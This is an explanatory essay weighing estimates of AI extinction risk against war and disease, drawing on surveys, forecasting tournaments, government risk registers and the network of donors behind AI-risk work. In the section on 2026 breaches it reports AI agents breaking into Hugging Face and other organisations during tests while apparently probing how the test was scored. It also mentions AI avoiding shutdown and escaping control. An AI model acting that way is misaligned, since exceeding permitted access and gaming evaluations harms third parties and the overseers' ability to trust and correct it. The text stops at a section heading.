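Most published estimates rank AI first, or level with one other danger, as a cause of human extinction, but it often ranks behind war or disease as a cause of smaller disasters. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave estimates that fit this pattern, as did a group of superforecasters in 2022 after months of argument. All the figures are guesses about an event that has never happened, and estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

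### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute asked participants at its conference on global catastrophic risks to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
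| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI ranks seventh of the eight causes for a million deaths, joint fifth for a billion, and joint first with nanotechnology weapons for extinction. Its median is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. Between a billion deaths and extinction, the median for nuclear war falls from 10% to 1%, and for natural pandemics from 5% to 0.05%. The extinction estimates matter most to anyone who gives extinction far more weight than other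 disasters, as people who put AI first usually do. The estimates for a million deaths would be more useful to a health ministry planning for the next emergency.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the medians are too high. They also warned that people tend to judge an event more likely when it is broken into parts or when an example comes easily to mind. The list of causes was incomplete, and several respondents added climate disasters or a totalitarian world government. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people answered, but all of them had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe.

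### Toby Ord's figures

The most widely quoted ranking is by Toby Ord, who worked at the same institute. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Aird (2020) lists his figures in a database of such estimates.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human goals | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% |
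| Other man-made dangers, including nanotechnology | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% |
| Volcanic super-eruptions | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% |
| All existential risks | 17% |

AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total. Nanotechnology, which tied with AI in 2008, is one item in a group that Ord put at 2% combined. This compares one person's estimates with those of many conference participants, but it suggests that a speculative danger can fall in the rankings without any event to disprove it.

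Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective, because "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". His figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, so AI would still rank higher if either figure were wrong by a factor of ten. But his figure for AI is only about three times his figure for engineered pandemics, so if the estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, they do not establish which of those two is the greater danger.

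Other people's estimates for AI in Aird's database range from 0.05%, from James Fodor, a critic of Ord, to 50%, from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Yet Fodor also put AI ahead of engineered pandemics, which he gave a 0.0002% chance of causing extinction. He examined only one way AI might go wrong, and he asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, estimated that a failure of alignment would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, then called this "kind of a random number" and said he would give different figures if asked again.

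Aird also warns that many of these people had probably seen one another's estimates. Someone who has read Ord's estimate of 10% may find it hard to take 0.1% seriously, a concern that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* also raises. Several similar estimates may therefore contain little more information than one.

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice*. Most of the existential risk had come from the possibility of extreme warming, which now looked less likely. The world was no longer on course for the worst of the standard emissions scenarios, and climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

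Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last big arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire, and Ord expected stockpiles to grow after decades of decline. His 2020 estimate was low partly because scientists knew of no way that a war with existing arsenals would lead to extinction, and larger arsenals would weaken that reason. But even if his estimate for nuclear war rose tenfold, it would be only 1%.

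Some changes lowered the risk from pandemics and others raised it. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, whereas the previous record was about ten years. But governments handled the crisis worse than Ord had expected and spent little on preparing for the next one. Language models might also help more people to make a dangerous pathogen.

The changes in AI were also mixed. When Ord wrote the book, the most advanced systems were game-playing agents that learned to beat an opponent by any means available. By 2024 they were language models, which do not pursue goals of their own unless somebody turns them into agents. Their training data also included a vast amount about human values, so the remaining difficulty was getting them to act on those values. Ord thought their abilities might level off near those of the people whose writing they learned from. But the largest companies in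 the world had begun to race one another. Ord's point about goals is less reassuring now, because companies have since turned language models into agents and run them in large numbers.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by having forecasters debate each other. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who have a track record of accuracy on short-term questions, and the rest were experts, mostly on particular dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants worked alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

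No organiser can reward a correct prediction of human extinction after the event. For questions that will take decades to settle, the institute instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. This gives them a reason to think carefully about other people's views, but it cannot correct an error that everybody shares.

The table shows the tournament's median estimates for the period to 2100, taken from the institute's report. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive. The experts' figure in each row comes from specialists in that danger.

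| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The superforecasters ranked nuclear war as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, nearly twice as likely as AI. For extinction they ranked AI first, about five times as likely as nuclear war. The experts ranked AI first for both. But AI specialists judged AI and nuclear specialists judged nuclear war, so the experts' ranking might only reflect greater pessimism among AI specialists. The superforecasters' figures don't have this problem, since the same people judged every danger.

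Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the experts and superforecasters did not arrive at figures both groups accepted. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce such figures, but after four months the AI specialists still thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

The institute investigated the reasons in a smaller study, published in 2024, with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds, such as whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid a shutdown. They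 expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could do such harm. A sceptic may agree that AI is a grave danger and still think that money spent this century should go to preventing nuclear war.

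The speed of AI progress also matters a great deal in the institute's more recent forecasts. In May and June 2026, it asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

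| Progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all such risk this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | About 67% |

If progress is rapid, AI clearly comes first, because it accounts for more of the risk than all the other causes combined. If progress is slow, AI might still be the largest single cause, depending on how the other 70% of the risk is divided among war, disease and everything else.

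The panel also disagreed about which catastrophes to count under AI. Some members thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others treated the older dangers as largely separate. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, the deaths could count under AI or under engineered pandemics. Moving such cases from one heading to the other could change the ranking even if nobody changed their view of how likely they are.

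### Surveys of AI researchers

Many more people have answered the surveys run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its staff write to everyone they can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. The table shows the four editions, with the year researchers answered each.

| Year | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Median date for an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply |
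|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% on the general question | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the fourth edition only in September 2026. The details here come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies, and removed those from people they had invited by mistake. On the general question, the mean answer was 18.3%, well above the median because some researchers gave very high figures. Across all versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since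 those companies now publish less.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* sets out three versions of the question, and each respondent gets one at random. The general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version covers only disasters that result from people's inability to control AI, and a third covers only the next 100 years.

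These surveys cannot show that AI ranks first, because nobody asked the researchers about nuclear war or pandemics. They show only that many people in the field take the danger seriously. Even among the dangers of AI, extinction was not the most common worry. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. That is consistent with a median of 10%, since a researcher can see a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

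The researchers also disagreed about what to do. In 2024, 34% said a faster pace of development would make them most optimistic, and 34% said a slower one would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Opinion may have shifted, but the surveys are hard to compare because they asked different questions.

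### How far to trust the numbers

Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters and objects in space. Nuclear war has a much poorer record, but it includes two bombed cities and decades of false alarms. There is no record from which to calculate a base rate, or past frequency, for extinction by AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

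Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, goes further, arguing in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. This is a fair complaint about a bare percentage, because no single outcome can show that 10% was wrong. But it applies equally to low estimates, so it is no reason to prefer 0.1%.

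The estimates also depend on who answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, of whom 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and few people spend years on a danger they don't believe in. In the AI Impacts surveys, worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. The organisers respond that they described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else.

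This is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the result. It also makes the result weaker as expert opinion, because people who have hardly considered a question have little basis for an answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Readers have to choose between people who know the arguments, most of whom found them convincing enough to pursue, and people who represent the field better but know the arguments less well.

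Small changes in wording can alter the answers. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for the question about losing control of AI and 5% for the general question. One person could not consistently hold both estimates, since every disaster from loss of control is also a disaster from AI. In 2024 the researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2098.

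The largest effect came from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament. Some participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than the other participants', a change that would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this only once, and that people who really meant one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. This is reasonable, but the experiment suggests that some people who say 5% mean little more than "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

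Figures that look the same may also refer to different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the 272 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 of a 10% chance that everyone would die.

| Estimate | The event | Period |
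|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% | Existential catastrophe | 100 years |
| Median AI researcher in 2024, 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit |
| Forecasting panel in 2026, 10% | More than a tenth of humanity dies, if AI progress is rapid | To 2100 |
| 272 AI risk experts, 10% | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | 5 years |
| Hubinger, over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |

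Hubinger's estimate is by far the most alarming. If the chance stayed at 10% per decade, it would come to about 65% over a century. The experts estimated the chance of a much milder event, one that could be met by a single very expensive cyberattack.

Language models now give the same answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 of them the general survey question. Human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models were trained on text that presumably includes discussion of the human estimates, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

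### The forecasters' record

One way to decide between the experts and the superforecasters is to compare their accuracy so far. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done equally well overall.

Neither did brilliantly. Simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue, performed well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but no more accurate than assuming that trends would continue. The institute also found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so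 selecting the most accurate short-term forecasters does not raise or lower the estimate of that risk.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In 2022 the superforecasters gave, on average, a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. Other forecasters have since made the same mistake. They predicted the best score that AI would reach by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that a new model passed their median forecast a year early.

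The superforecasters seem to have learned from this. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

These errors are some reason to think the superforecasters' 2022 figures were too low. The 2026 panel thought an AI catastrophe was about five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow, so anyone who wrongly expected slow progress should raise their estimate. But a forecaster can misjudge how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that people will keep control of it, a belief that none of the 38 questions tested.

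### What the breaches of 2026 add

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers did not know at the time, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

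The breaches are better evidence for the basic worry than the game-playing programs that paused Tetris or missed the coin, because capable agents worked together to attack a real company while pursuing a goal that sounded harmless. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes this as part of what people who fear AI have long predicted. The breaches also weaken the argument that developers would notice dangerous behaviour in time to correct it.

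The breaches are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents did not try to harm anyone physically, and OpenAI contained them once it understood what had happened. Killing eight billion people would also take far more than breaking into a computer. People most often mention an engineered virus as the route. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making one depends on so many steps in the right order that it would probably fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a much cleverer system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. The breaches do not settle this disagreement. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger himself said that the risk from present models was low and that his estimate was about future ones.

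The breaches should raise an estimate only if they are more likely in a world heading for extinction by AI than in one that is not. Someone who put the chance of extinction by AI at 5%, and thought such breaches twice as likely in a world heading for it, should raise their estimate to about 9.5%. A superforecaster who began at 0.38% and made the same assumption should raise theirs to only about 0.76%, so the first estimate would still be about 13 times the second. If careless testing and capable software would produce such breaches in either world, neither estimate should change much.

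The same calculation could still affect the ranking of smaller catastrophes. The superforecasters of 2022 gave AI a 2.1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and nuclear war 4%. If breaches like these were twice as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that wasn't, the figure for AI would rise to about 4.1%, about the same as for nuclear war. Both the tournament and the 2026 panel finished before the attack on Hugging Face, so neither set of forecasts reflects it.

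The breaches may also have made a catastrophe less likely. Some members of the 2026 panel had expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. In September Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing the company's development of AI, and Dario Amodei called publicly for slower development and for outsiders to help evaluate the models. The forecasters would also have to guess whether the companies will slow down for long enough to matter.

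## Do other bodies that compare global risks agree?

Most do not. AI now appears on the main lists of global dangers published by organisations that were not set up around AI, but seldom near the top. One exception is a 2015 report with an author from the Future of Humanity Institute, but its estimate for AI was so vague that AI could have come either first or last. The disagreement with Tallinn and Ord is smaller than it looks, because most of these lists cover harm to countries and economies over a few years. A danger can rank low on such a list and still be the most likely cause of human extinction.

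### Two years ahead or ten

The clearest ranking is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. The Forum asked over 1,300 people to estimate the severity of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten. AI rose further from the two-year ranking to the ten-year ranking than any other risk.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conflict between states | 1 | Below 10 |
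| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Armed conflict involving states | 5 | Below 10 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |

Respondents apparently expect AI to do much less harm than a trade war by 2028, but a great deal by 2036. On the ten-year list AI ranks above armed conflict and infectious disease, as it does in Tallinn's ranking. But the top three risks on the list are all environmental, whereas Tallinn leaves climate change out of his top three. The Forum's respondents did not have to consider humanity's survival. The Forum counts anything that would harm a large share of the world's population, economy or natural resources as a global risk, and bad weather can do that every year.

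The Forum also asked respondents to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came eighth, with 4% of the answers, or roughly fifty people. It can rank eighth here and 30th for severity over two years because this question counts only the people who put AI first, while the severity score also includes ratings from everyone who thinks it hardly matters yet.

### Why AI has no score in Britain

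The British government's National Risk Register is a tool for emergency planners. The 2026 edition has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes highly unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They assess accidents and natural hazards over the next five years and attacks over the next two. A pandemic and a failure of the water supply both get the highest impact score, and officials put the chance of a pandemic at 5–25%.

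AI has no score because the UK government classes it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change that gradually wears a country down, and leaves such risks off the chart. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 of them without ranking them or giving probabilities. AI's absence from the chart therefore does not mean that officials think it a small danger.

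Even with a score, AI could not stand out as a threat to humanity's survival. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives a scenario the top mark for deaths once it kills more than 1,000 people, so 2,000 deaths in Britain would get the same mark as the death of everyone there. The scores also cover mainly domestic effects, which may be sensible for emergency planning but does not help in ranking existential risks. In the 2026 edition, for example, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies has a lower impact score than a loss of drinking water.

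The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes an Australian study in which 64 experts in AI and governance used the British method to score five AI threats. They estimated a 10–20% chance that, within five years, a laboratory would lose control of a model and cause at least moderate harm. The researchers concluded that this risk was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequences.

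The comparison overstates AI's relative danger, because "moderate" harm began at more than nine deaths or $20 million, whereas Britain's 5–25% is for a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. The Australian experts also worried less about loss of control than about AI giving people access to dangerous abilities, such as building biological weapons. They thought such access was 40–50% likely to cause at least moderate harm.

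### Lists that include the end of civilisation

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock forward by four seconds on 27 January 2026, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Its Science and Security Board sets the Clock every year after consulting a Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026). Jaan Tallinn is also a sponsor.

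The board moves the Clock's hands according to whether people have taken steps against dangers that could end civilisation, as UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains. The loss of a treaty could therefore move the hands even if the chance of war had barely changed. The time on the Clock is not a probability and does not refer to a fixed period.

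The clock has one setting for all dangers, so it cannot rank them, but the board's wording suggests an order. In a passage quoted by Science Japan, the board lists nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology before "the potential threat of artificial intelligence", and AI is the only one of the four it calls potential.

The research organisation RAND compared six dangers for the United States government: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. Congress had required an assessment in a 2022 law, according to *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, a summary of the findings from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition close to this field's own, covering events that would significantly harm or set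 back civilisation across the world, and also considers extinction.

RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter on the report, states that the overall risk had been growing and would probably grow further over the next decade. RAND did not expect the danger from supervolcanoes, asteroids or comets to increase, so any growth has to come from the other four risks, which include AI. This supports paying attention to AI but does not rank it first, because a danger can grow quickly and still be smaller than the others.

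The Global Challenges Foundation, which a Swedish investor set up, came closest to the institutes' ranking. In *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015), Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the chance of an "infinite impact", meaning that everyone dies or civilisation collapses and never recovers. They gave nuclear war 0.005% over a hundred years, synthetic biology 0.01%, and AI a range of 0–10%.

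AI would be a thousand times as dangerous as synthetic biology at the top of that range and no danger at all at the bottom. Giving a range was more honest than picking a number from the middle, but it leaves AI without a definite rank. The estimate is also not independent support, because Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

### Do they mean the same dangers from AI?

Other bodies that compare global risks usually agree only in part. In its 2026 statement on disruptive technologies, the Bulletin's board discusses three main dangers from AI, each of which would make an older danger worse. AI might help somebody design a new pathogen, commanders might rely on it too heavily in decisions about nuclear weapons, and it might spread so much false information that societies could not deal with nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

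The head of US Strategic Command had said that a person would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems advising that person. The board replied that having a human in the process would not remove the danger if people depended on a system whose reasoning they could not inspect. People would then formally keep control but might no longer use it, which resembles Tallinn's fear that armies will delegate one decision after another to machines.

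The board does not discuss a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control. The Bulletin says its work on nuclear weapons, climate change and new technologies is based on the belief that "because humans created them, we can control them". Bostrom and Yudkowsky think humans might not be able to control a superintelligence. If they are right, the Bulletin's long experience with nuclear weapons is a poor guide to the most serious danger from AI, because a superintelligence, unlike a warhead, could try to stop people from dismantling it.

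British officials make the same distinction in their risk documents. The AI chapter of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons. It warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but does not discuss losing control of it. A parliamentary question in February 2026 asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the science and technology department already had them in a separate AI risk register. The next National Risk Register came out in July, and its guide still lists AI as a chronic risk.

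The World Economic Forum's report mainly covers what AI could do to labour markets, societies and global security. None of this has to involve a machine with goals of its own. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of RAND's authors, also described gradual damage when he told a RAND event in 2024 that AI might be "a slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens the institutions and freedom of choice people need for a meaningful life. Such damage could be existential if it became permanent, but it would not look like Bostrom's treacherous turn.

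Loss of control has since become a more ordinary subject at RAND. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) list it with cyberattacks and biological weapons as a catastrophe that laws might help prevent. They asked 24 American experts which measures looked most promising, but did not rank AI against other dangers.

### Has AI risen since 2023?

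The World Economic Forum's 2023 survey had no separate heading for AI. AI ranked sixth on the survey's ten-year list in 2024 and 2025, and fifth in 2026. Much of AI's rise since 2023 therefore came from giving it a separate heading.

AI entered Britain's register in 2023, when the government mentioned misinformation and lost economic competitiveness, according to Tech Monitor. By 2026 officials were also warning that AI made cyber attacks faster and easier. That year they added cyber attacks on data centres and on the water system, each with a 5–25% chance and up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. If an attacker used AI in either case, the register would count the deaths under cyber attacks. Because it sorts disasters by what happens rather than by cause, AI can become more dangerous without moving up the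 list.

The Bulletin and RAND do not give rankings, so they have none that could have changed. The British register came out in the same month as the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the other lists came out earlier, so probably none of them reflects the attack.

### Past data and the choice of experts

British departments estimate the likelihood of floods and accidents from data, models and expert judgement. They can count past floods, but for an AI catastrophe they have to either rely on opinion or handle AI separately, and Britain does the latter. A method that depends on past events generally ranks familiar dangers above new ones. This is a reason not to read much into AI's low position, but it doesn't show that AI should rank higher.

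The results also depend on which experts are asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed specialists, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The Forum's much broader group ranked AI 30th of 33 risks over two years. The specialists' longer period and low threshold for a catastrophe explain some of the difference, but nearly all of them had also chosen to work on the dangers of AI. The Forum's respondents had less reason to exaggerate those dangers, but most probably knew less about the subject.

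The best way to separate these causes is to ask the same people about every danger and change only the size of the disaster. In both the 2008 Oxford survey and the 2022 superforecasters' answers, AI ranked higher for larger disasters. Much of the difference between the institutes' rankings and those of the other bodies could therefore remain even if they all agreed on the probabilities.

### The case against ranking single risks

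Seth Baum, who reviewed Bostrom's 2008 survey of the field, co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 with Tony Barrett. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018), they argue for studying all the dangers together to find the best ways to reduce the total risk, because one action may affect several dangers. Nuclear power, for instance, may slow climate change but make it easier for more countries to build nuclear weapons.

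Suppose the existential risk from AI is 3%, and the combined risk from nuclear war, volcanoes and asteroids is 0.6%. A grant for AI safety would remove a hundredth of the AI risk, or 0.03 percentage points. For the same money, a plan to feed people when smoke or dust ruins harvests would remove a tenth of the combined risk from the other three, or 0.06 points. The food plan would reduce existential risk twice as much, even though AI is five times as dangerous as the other three together. A donor who considered only projects on the top-ranked risk would miss it.

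This is a strong objection to funding work on dangers in order of their rank, but funders still need to estimate the size of each danger. If the risk from AI were 10%, the same grant would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk, more than the food plan would. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's approach therefore depends on the same uncertain estimate of AI risk as the case for putting AI first.

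General preparations also help less against some dangers than others. The British government keeps stockpiles and response teams that it can use whatever the cause of an emergency, because a flood and a cyber attack may both leave people without water. Such measures work only if some people survive and are free to help. They would do little against a superintelligence that had taken control and did not want people to recover.

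The approach is more persuasive where risks overlap. For example, a treaty that kept AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons would reduce the danger from both, and a nuclear or AI specialist who counted only the benefit to their own field would underestimate its value.

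## Does the ranking reflect evidence, or a small network of people and money?

A small group of people who know one another spread the idea that AI is the greatest danger, and a few donors paid for much of the work on it. But the fear is older than this network, and some scientists who did not need its money have come to share it. The network's influence matters most for the probability estimates, because anyone can check the steps of an argument, but a reader who accepts a figure of 10% is trusting the judgement of whoever chose it.

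### How the people and institutions are connected

One of the earliest links was the blog Overcoming Bias, which began in 2006 with the support of the Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky, the founder of another institute, published the argument there that helped persuade Tallinn, who later donated to both fields of work. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new forum, LessWrong, which Lightcone Infrastructure now runs with help from Tallinn's fund. Conferences also connected people and changed minds. DeepMind's founders reached Thiel through the Singularity Summit, and the 2015 Puerto Rico conference helped change Karnofsky's mind.

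The groups were also physically close. In Oxford, Bostrom's institute shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the danger, started as a project at MIRI in Berkeley. Several people have since moved between the institutes, their donors, AI companies and government.

| Person | Institutes, donors and public bodies | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
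| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founded two institutes; donor to MIRI; member of a United Nations advisory group on AI | Director of DeepMind; early investor in Anthropic |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founded GiveWell; ran Open Philanthropy | On OpenAI's board until 2021; joined Anthropic in 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Ran MIRI, then worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy | On Anthropic's board until 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser to Open Philanthropy; head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute from 2024 | Researcher at OpenAI; early trustee of Anthropic |
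| Jason Matheny | Worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and in the White House; head of RAND from 2022 | Early trustee of Anthropic |

Some of the links were personal. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed in the grant notice that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped start Anthropic, whose seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was another early investor in Anthropic.

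The network has also paid to place people in politics. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix (*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024) that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

None of this shows that anyone gave a dishonest opinion. People in most small fields know one another, and those who fear a danger most are the most likely to work on it. But agreement among MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic's founders should not count as four independent judgements.

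RAND is a useful test of how much donors can influence these rankings. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in 2023, and Tallinn's fund has supported it too, yet RAND's 2024 comparison of six global dangers did not put AI first. Either the donors did not influence that report, or they influenced it too little to produce the ranking they presumably would have liked.

### How a few donors can shape a field

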